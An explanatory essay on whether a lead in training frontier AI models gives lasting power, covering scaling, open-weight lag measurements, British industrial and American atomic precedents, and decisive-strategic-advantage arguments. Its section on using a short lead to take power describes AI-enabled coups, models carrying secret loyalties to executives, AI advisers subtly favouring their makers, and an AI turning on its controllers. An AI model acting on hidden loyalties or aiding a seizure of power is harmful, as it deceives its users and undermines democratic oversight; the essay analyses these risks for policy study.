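# Does a lead in training AI models give lasting power?

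## Why a lead in training might give lasting power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Few companies train such models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind. Staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive, and many executives and politicians believe that whoever is ahead will hold power over everyone else, possibly permanently. Others think such leads are short, because followers can cheaply copy what the leader spent heavily to discover. Both views are based on how companies make these models and what they own afterwards.

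### Making a model and running it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. The skills models learn in this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

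Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. More compute produces a better model, and the improvement is fairly predictable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, helped to document these "scaling laws". His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the pattern with made-up figures: if a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On these figures, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a rival with half the leader's budget falls only about six points short.

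Companies can also improve their models through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for less training compute. Amodei guessed in the same essay that this progress was about fourfold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. At Amodei's rate, a company that repeats last year's training run on the same chips with the new methods has four times the effective compute, and a follower who knows those methods can reach last year's level with a quarter of the training compute.

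The training run that produces the finished model is the last step of a much longer search. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models that it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs were also a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, at about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

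Once the training run is over, the developer owns a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. Each copy then needs only chips and electricity to answer questions or do work, and the computing this takes is called inference compute. Training is therefore a large fixed cost, like developing a drug or shooting a film. A $5 billion training run costs $5 per user for a company with a billion users and $500 per user for a company with ten million, while the cost of serving each user stays the same. A company with many customers can afford a training budget that would ruin a company with few.

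Two things complicate the comparison with films. First, the total cost of running the copies is high. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Second, developers have to pay the fixed cost again for every generation, because customers can leave for a better model.

An actor's cognitive power, meaning the amount and quality of AI work it can direct, depends on how capable its models are and how many copies it can run. A company with the second-best model and five times the chips may get more done than the company with the best model, at least on work that many copies can share. Who can run copies depends on how the developer releases the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all, but anyone can download and run an open-weight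 model. Its developer cannot recall it, and a rival with enough chips can use it without having paid for the training.

### Four claims that sound like one

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". The remark combines at least four claims: that a few actors control the training of the best models, that this control gives them a lead in capability, that the lead gives them power over others, and that this power lasts. Each claim can be true while the next is false, as an invented example shows.

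Suppose that a company, Alder, owns nine tenths of the world's AI chips and its only rival, Birch, owns the rest. If Birch discovers training methods that get the same result with a ninth of the compute, the two companies have equal effective compute, and Alder's models are no better than Birch's. If Alder makes the discovery instead, its model can design medicines that Birch's cannot. But each medicine still needs years of trials, hospitals can keep buying the old ones, and the government caps the price. Alder has a clear lead and some profit, but it cannot force anyone to do what it wants.

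Suppose the same model can also find security holes in every bank's software. Alder then has power over others, because it decides which banks hear about their holes and which stay exposed. Eight months later, Birch releases an open-weight model that finds the same holes, the banks run it themselves, and Alder loses that power. Alder could have kept it by staying ahead, with newer models that find holes Birch's model misses, or by using the eight months to get something Birch could not later take away, such as ownership of the banks.

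America's large advantage in chips has come with only a modest lead in AI models. American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models only about six months behind. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and found a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

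The sharpest objections are to the step from lead to power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide what a country can do. Even people who firmly believe the lead is important accept part of this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks model intelligence as the most important of four fronts, alongside domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political resilience. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that people in Washington who wanted the United States "further ahead" could not tell her how far would be enough, and without an answer nobody can tell whether a given lead confers that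 power.

### The case that a lead feeds itself

Anthropic's paper also argues that a lead can last because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A developer with more chips can run more experiments, which produce more algorithmic progress, and better methods get more out of each chip. Anthropic thinks that tighter American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The policies it asks for would hold back its competitors, so it has an interest in making this argument, but that doesn't affect whether the mechanism is real.

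The best model also attracts customers, whose payments help buy the chips for the next one. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenAI alone has committed around $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Secrecy slows the followers. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

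The most far-reaching part of the argument concerns AI that does AI research. If the best model is also the best researcher, its owner improves its AI faster than anyone else, and the gap grows. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage" in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, goes further, arguing that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid enough explosion of machine intelligence (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). This argument rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large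 enough to let its holder dominate the world.

Amadori and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the strong version of this argument must assume that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can hold or widen the gap indefinitely. Amodei's report from the summer is relevant to the first assumption, but it does not settle whether the gap widens, since followers can use AI for research too. In an old pitch to investors, cited in the same paper, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. With 2026 nearly over, the Chinese developers are still about half a year behind.

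### The case that a lead leaks away

The argument that a lead erodes is that if most of OpenAI's $5 billion goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can avoid most of that spending. Denain and Wu make this point and name several ways to learn it: publications, rumour, close study of how a rival's model behaves, or news that something is possible. Researchers who change employers also take much of this knowledge with them. Followers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

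ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying in the leader's slipstream. Followers can also save money without copying, because specialized training data that the leaders bought at a premium goes on wider sale months later for far less, and newer chips do the same arithmetic at lower cost. Releasing open weights then makes the result available to everyone. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, argues for releasing the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

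Epoch AI, Denain and Wu's research group, concluded from figures like these that a company can hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because whatever appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available in under a year. In July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at a record low of 6% and asked how long American supremacy would last, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

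There is little direct evidence that followers save compute on experiments. If they do, they should be able to put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call their three data points inconclusive.

The arguments that a lead erodes and that it lasts conflict less than they seem to. The first is most convincing about a fixed level of capability, since many companies will be able to do next year what only one can do today. The second is about relative position. Amodei accepts that the cost of reaching any given level falls fast, but replies that companies put the savings straight into smarter models, so the leader has moved ahead by the time the follower reaches its old level. Both arguments can be right, in which case the follower stays six months behind year after year. How much that matters depends on how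 much progress happens in six months. When progress is slow, the two companies have similar products, but if AI research speeds up severalfold, the same gap could mean quite different levels of ability.

### One firm, a handful of firms, one country

"Concentration" can refer to one company, a few companies or the country they work in, and evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

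No AI company has kept the lead for long so far, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers one person or company having too much power to be one of the two main dangers of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

Membership of the leading group is more stable than the ranking within it. Epoch AI measures the computing capacity of American developers in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could easily be ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI has well under a third of the total for the five. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they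 use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which gives those companies some power over them. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the group is shrinking and that the others will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A country's lead is the same whichever of its companies is ahead. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. But a national lead gives the government power only if it can direct the companies. Segal points to the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations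 in Iran. In China, he writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

As of December 2026, an American company leads its Chinese competitors on every common measure. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the highest of any public model. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

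The gap looks smaller on an early version of the Artificial Analysis index, which lacks recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The engineer Sebastian Raschka still uses that version so that he can compare models across the years, and on 3 December he had Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. According to HeadTopics, in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the Kimi model equalled, on the day of its release, a Claude model that had come out 64 days before. Both rankings cover only models that the public can use. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

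## Earlier technological leads: British industry and the American atomic monopoly

The American lead over China in AI is about half a year. Britain's industry was once more than thirty years ahead of America's, and the United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. Both governments tried to protect their lead, Britain mainly with export bans and the United States mainly with secrecy, and both lost it. What each achieved with its lead before then is as relevant to AI as how it lost it.

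### British industry

Britain's early lead came largely from machines for making cloth, such as Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769, which spun cotton. Parliament tried to keep such machines and the people who understood them in the country. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. The laws covered metalwork, clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles. From 1749 it was a crime to entice a worker in any British manufacture to leave the country. An Irish law of 1785 set the penalty in the textile trades at a £500 fine and a year in prison.

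The workers mattered at least as much as the machines. In 1783 a spinning mule, then one of the newest British machines, reached Philadelphia. Even Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, could not assemble the mule.

Foreigners tried to recruit skilled British workers. Pennsylvania paid the mechanic John Hague £100 in 1788, and Samuel Slater read about the payment in a newspaper, left Derbyshire and took his skills to Rhode Island. French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops and offered high wages. They sent some of their recruits back to England for newer machines and more workers. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, was one of many who left Britain illegally, according to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*. Other foreigners took designs, including the American Francis Cabot Lowell, who took the design of the power loom in 1810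 and 1811.

British officials could do little to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found in the Board of Trade's records that the controls became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. When customs officers in Boston asked Samuel Mearbeck how he had left England with his cutlery tools without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem defending false oaths, and they laughed. Parliament let skilled workers leave from the mid-1820s and ended the controls on exporting machinery in 1843.

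Britain's share of world manufacturing nevertheless kept growing for decades after that. The percentages below come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
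| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A separate series, in the Modern History Sourcebook, puts Britain at 14% of world industrial production in 1913.

America's lag behind Britain also closed late. Macmillan's *National and International Variations* reproduces the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrialization per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Britain stood at 25 in 1830. If one draws straight lines between the dates in the index, the United States reached that level around 1865, a lag of 35 years. The same method gives a lag of about 37 years for Britain's 1860 level, 24 for its 1880 level and 7 for its 1900 level. By 1913 America was ahead, at 126 to Britain's 115.

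British techniques leaked abroad from the 1780s onward, but for most of a century the leaks did not close the gap. An American with a stolen loom design still had to build the mills, train the workers and pay for both. Much of America's later catch-up came from its size. In 1900 the United States still made only 69% as much per head as Britain, but it made more in total because it had more people. More chips can make up for weaker AI models in a similar way.

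Britain's industrial lead gave it the most power over societies that were far behind. It ruled India, where industrial output per head fell during the nineteenth century. It had no such control over France, Germany or the United States, which were a few decades behind and could defend themselves.

The comparison with AI is weakest on theft. The spinning mule in Philadelphia was useless without a mechanic, but anyone with suitable chips and ordinary technical staff can run stolen model weights. Theft could therefore help a rival catch up in AI much faster than it helped Britain's rivals, at least if the thief has enough computing power.

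### The American atomic monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Most American officials had expected it to last longer. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that another country might need up to 20 years. Groves knew that an organization under his control had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. The shortage slowed the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once countries looked for it. In September 1948 the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953.

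Espionage explains part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions and told them how to detonate a bomb by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it goes off. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a history of the Soviet project, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which would mean that the spies saved it two or three years.

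Soviet physicists could make good use of what the spies sent because their own research between 1939 and 1941 had already gone far towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. They later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

For years the stolen information produced little urgency in Moscow. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The bombing of Hiroshima ended that suspicion. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed the decree that created a crash programme (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Groves had judged the Soviet economy by normal standards, and Gordin argues that he overlooked how much Stalin could extract from it by force.

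The monopoly did not bring dominance, partly because the United States had so few bombs. The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* counts 2 American bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could deliver them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. Secrecy made things worse. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) notes that planners assumed in one war plan that they would have at least 100 bombs, when the stockpile in June 1948 was barely 50.

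The Soviet army was much stronger in Europe than the Western forces facing it. American intelligence thought Soviet troops could overrun the continent in about six months. In May 1949 a committee set up by the American military chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

Stalin knew from Fuchs roughly how small the American stockpile was. He feared that any concession would invite more pressure, so he adopted what he called a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". In June 1948, while the United States still had its atomic monopoly, he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

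The American atomic monopoly appears to have helped deter the Soviet Union from attacking, without making Stalin give up anything he already held. He dropped his demands for an occupation zone in Japan and for control of the Turkish Straits, and he accepted defeat when American aircraft got around the Berlin blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the monopoly, but concedes that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders reasoned about Berlin. Holloway adds that the bomb gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe.

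The American atomic monopoly is good evidence of what a reluctant government can get from a technological lead, but it is hard to say whether a more ruthless one could have got more. Truman held the whole military budget to about $15 billion and kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime. The stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, and a country preparing to use its monopoly would presumably have started building earlier. The idea of a preventive war was widespread among American planners, but Gentile notes that attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

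AI also differs from atomic bombs in that it can earn money and design better AI. A follower with a modest nuclear arsenal can deter the leader, but nobody knows whether there is a level of AI at which a follower could safely stop trying to catch up.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's argument depends on AI's ability to speed up its own development, which bombs lack. If the speedup is large enough, capabilities may rise very fast in what he and others call an intelligence explosion. The first project to go through one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, take control of the world and stop its rivals from ever catching up.

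How likely this is depends on how long the explosion takes compared with the lag. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will finish a one-month explosion before the rival starts, but in a ten-year explosion the rival will be only slightly weaker throughout.

Many people expect something closer to the second case. They point out that sudden jumps in technology are rare, that one project is unlikely to discover more than the rest of the world combined, and that weaker countries can form coalitions against a strong one. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress would be gradual but argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

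His argument had three main steps:

1. A lead of thirty years would have been decisive at several points in the past three centuries. If the Germany of 1939 had gone back to 1910, for example, it would probably have beaten the whole world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length should be decisive too.
2. Leads of roughly this length are common in technology. He thought a year's gap between the best project and the second best was normal.
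3. The leader could keep its lead while progress accelerated. It would use everything that others published and also its own secret discoveries, so it would know more than any rival even if the rivals together discovered more. Spies and leakers would not become 10 to 100 times faster, and investors could support a company for years without a profit.

Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over in a world like this. He knew that Britain had tried and failed to hoard its technology, but argued that technology leaks far more from a whole economy than from one AI project. In response to the point about coalitions, he argued that AI research is harder to pool across countries than trade because it depends on a small number of gifted people talking face to face.

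He later withdrew his argument for the third step. He had mistakenly treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lag measured in time. Suppose a leader knows 100 things its rival does not, and each learns 100 new things a year. The rival is a year behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, each learns 1,000 things a year, and the same 100 things put the rival only about five weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader now needs to know 1,000 things its rival does not.

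How a lead changes as progress accelerates depends on the source of the acceleration. If each project speeds up only through its own secret discoveries, the leader's advantage in capability grows, but the follower stays the same length of time behind. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, those ideas speed up both projects at once, and the time lag shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

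He kept the first two steps, that a lag of four months to three years would probably be decisive at such speeds and that lags of this length are reasonably common. He also still thought that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if progress was uneven enough, for instance if the company did 30% of the research that mattered. He allowed that power might depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is. If it does, his correction matters less, because that number can grow while the lag shrinks.

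The atomic case shows a weakness in the first step, which is that turning knowledge into weapons takes time. The Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have its tanks and aircraft already built. The United States knew how to make atomic bombs in 1945, but it took four years to accumulate 170 of them. A company that did thirty years of research in four months would have had only those four months to build anything with it. Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no factories, and sufficiently capable AI might also speed up construction.

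### Using a short lead to take power

A leader that expects others to catch up can use its head start to get something they cannot later take from it, as Alder might have done by buying the banks. The most valuable such thing is control of a government. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might make a government easier to seize. Hadshar also wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden.

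She argues that seizing power usually requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do these people's jobs, a small group that controls the systems no longer needs their consent. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him personally, even against the law. A company might build secret loyalty to its executives into models it sells to the army. An actor far ahead in hacking might take over or disable others' military systems. The force need not be large, because a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

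Hadshar also considers routes other than force. A company or country could become richer than the rest of the world combined, or AI advisers could subtly favour their makers, so that people fail to notice what is happening or to organize against it.

Once in power, the group would no longer depend as much on having the best model. Strikes do not hurt a government whose economy runs on AI, and an uprising has little chance against an automated army. AI systems could carry out a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator's death. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down either.

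This argument can hold even if followers catch up within months, because the lead has to last only long enough for someone to act. Fast followers do make the plan harder, though. Secret loyalties, for example, are hardest to detect when nobody outside the company has AI of similar quality. If a rival were six months behind, a government could use the rival's models to inspect the ones it was buying, but a loyalty that went unnoticed at first might already be in place by the time the rival caught up.

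Existing institutions are another obstacle. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces have good reason to test autonomous weapons carefully before relying on them. Hadshar replies that competition or a conflict between great powers could rush them. Most people who hold power today would also lose it in a takeover, so they have strong reason to resist if they can see what is happening. Truman's restraint offers limited comfort, because he needed many people's cooperation to use the bomb, and a less scrupulous leader with AI might not.

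Controlling one government would also not be enough to control the world. Someone who seized power in Washington would still face China, which has its own army, nuclear weapons and advanced AI models. To gain lasting power worldwide, the new regime would have to widen its lead over its rivals or disarm them, and both raise the same difficulties as Bostrom's and Kokotajlo's arguments.

Finally, the plotters would have to trust their AI. Developers cannot yet reliably make models pursue the goals they intend, and an AI capable of overthrowing a government on someone's behalf might also turn on that person.

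## GPT-4 and how quickly open-weight models matched closed ones

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, spent about a year at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. It is a well-documented case of an AI lead from beginning to end, though the lead gave OpenAI nothing like the power that Hadshar describes. Enough time has passed to see when rivals matched GPT-4, when anyone could download a model as good, and how far the price of that performance fell.

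### From a $40 million training run to a gaming PC

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. The figure covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, since their owner could use them again afterwards. With experiments and failed attempts, the hardware cost came to about $90 million, and salaries added tens of millions more. A rival also had to get hold of the chips, which cost about $800 million to buy with their servers and networking.

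Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, another closed model, was the first rival to match GPT-4 on the index. It came out in March 2024 and scored 127 to GPT-4's 126. Open-weight models followed within weeks. In April, Meta's Llama 3 70B passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In May, about 14 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the index, which Epoch AI counts as a tie. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's score in July with 128.

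Meta matched GPT-4 partly by using nearly twice as much training compute. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, came within a point of GPT-4 with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, better methods would have cut the compute needed to between a fifth and a sixth in the 15 months between the two releases, so Alibaba's result is roughly what one would expect.

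The price of GPT-4's level of performance fell even faster. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, and GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched or beat GPT-4 on various tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that price was $2.19 by May 2024 and $0.18 by February 2025. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it was already $0.13 by May 2024, but GPT-4's score was easy to match because it answered only a third of the questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter right. Every model that set a new low price on the general-knowledge test was a closed model from OpenAI or Google. Open models may have pushed these prices down, but competition between closed developers could have done the same without them.

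By June 2024, a model close to GPT-4 could also run on a gaming PC. Google's Gemma 2 27B has 27 billion parameters, about as many as fit on Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card if each is stored in four bits. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the science questions, by 36% to 31%, and narrowly on Chatbot Arena. It scored 123 on the capability index, a little above that version but below the original GPT-4. In August 2025, Epoch found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card were generally 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

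However, most people cannot run the best open-weight models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 540 gigabytes even when compressed. The RTX 5090, the successor to the 4090, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

GPT-4's lead lasted a year and then disappeared within about four months, partly because OpenAI had not tried very hard to extend it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that OpenAI built the next versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, which scored 135 on the index and was a "reasoning" model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning, so followers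 now have to improve faster to catch up than they did with GPT-4.

### The Google memo

A few weeks after GPT-4 came out, a Google engineer, identified by Fortune (2023) as Luke Sernau, predicted in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead. The memo's title, "We have no moat", used the investor Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

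Sernau's main evidence was what had happened to LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in early March 2023. Within weeks, volunteers and university groups had made it follow instructions, run on a laptop and chat almost as well as commercial products. Many of them relied on low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to retrain a model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to those weights as a correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has almost 17 million entries, while two tables of 4,096 by 2 have about 16,000 between them, roughly a thousandth as many to train.

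A group at Berkeley spent $100 training a model called Koala, and more than half the time users either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference. Sernau concluded that small models that many people could improve quickly would beat giant ones. He also concluded that secrecy was pointless while researchers kept moving between companies, and that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models, as it later did with Gemma.

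He was right that Google and OpenAI could not keep a given level of quality to themselves, but he expected others to catch up sooner than they did. He wrote that open developers were working "in weeks, not months", but they needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which was already on sale when he wrote the memo. In August 2023, a new version of Vicuna, one of the models he had praised, was still 130 points behind GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which means people would prefer GPT-4's answer about two times out of three.

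He was also wrong about who would catch up. The open-weight models that matched GPT-4 came from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from the volunteers, who were adjusting a model that Meta had paid to train. The three companies trained large new models from scratch, which he had called "the hard path" in the memo. Catching up with open-weight models therefore still depends on some company being willing to pay for a large training run and give away the result.

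His prediction about customers is harder to judge, because he assumed the free model would be about as good as the paid one. For most of the time since, the best closed models have been better, and people have paid for them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue between May 2025 and August 2026.

### How to measure a lag

GPT-4 is one model, and a general figure for the lag requires a way to compare hundreds. This is difficult because few models have taken the same tests, and because tests stop being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around both problems by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two:

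expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have taken different tests can be compared if a third model has taken both, because its scores show how much harder one test is than the other. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

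On this scale, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best closed model on the market, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 6 points higher, at 157.7. Measured in time, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025.

Such a lag is the time open-weight models took to match what closed models could do some months ago. Nobody can yet measure how long the closed models now in the lead will stay ahead.

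The main measurements so far are these:

| Published | Tests | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Mid-2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Mid-2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
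| August 2026 | Four benchmarks of long computer tasks | 4.8 to 6 months |

The June figure comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the August one from Cloutier and colleagues. No general measurement is newer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about 7 months on a furniture assembly test in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months in hacking skills in October. HeadTopics reported a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is relative to a single Claude model, and another closed model may have reached that level earlier.

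### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Every score on the Epoch index is uncertain because it depends on which benchmarks a model was tested on. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times, each time from a different random sample of the benchmark scores. For its May figure, it treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably somewhat worse can pass. If the open-weight model must have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grows from four months to six. Six months also fits better with the 8-point gap, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

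Epoch's two figures do not show that the lag grew from three months to four, because Epoch calculated the averages in different ways and the uncertainty in the earlier figure runs from about one month to five. The lag also varied widely around that earlier average. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind GPT-4, but two months later Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the market and stayed level until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

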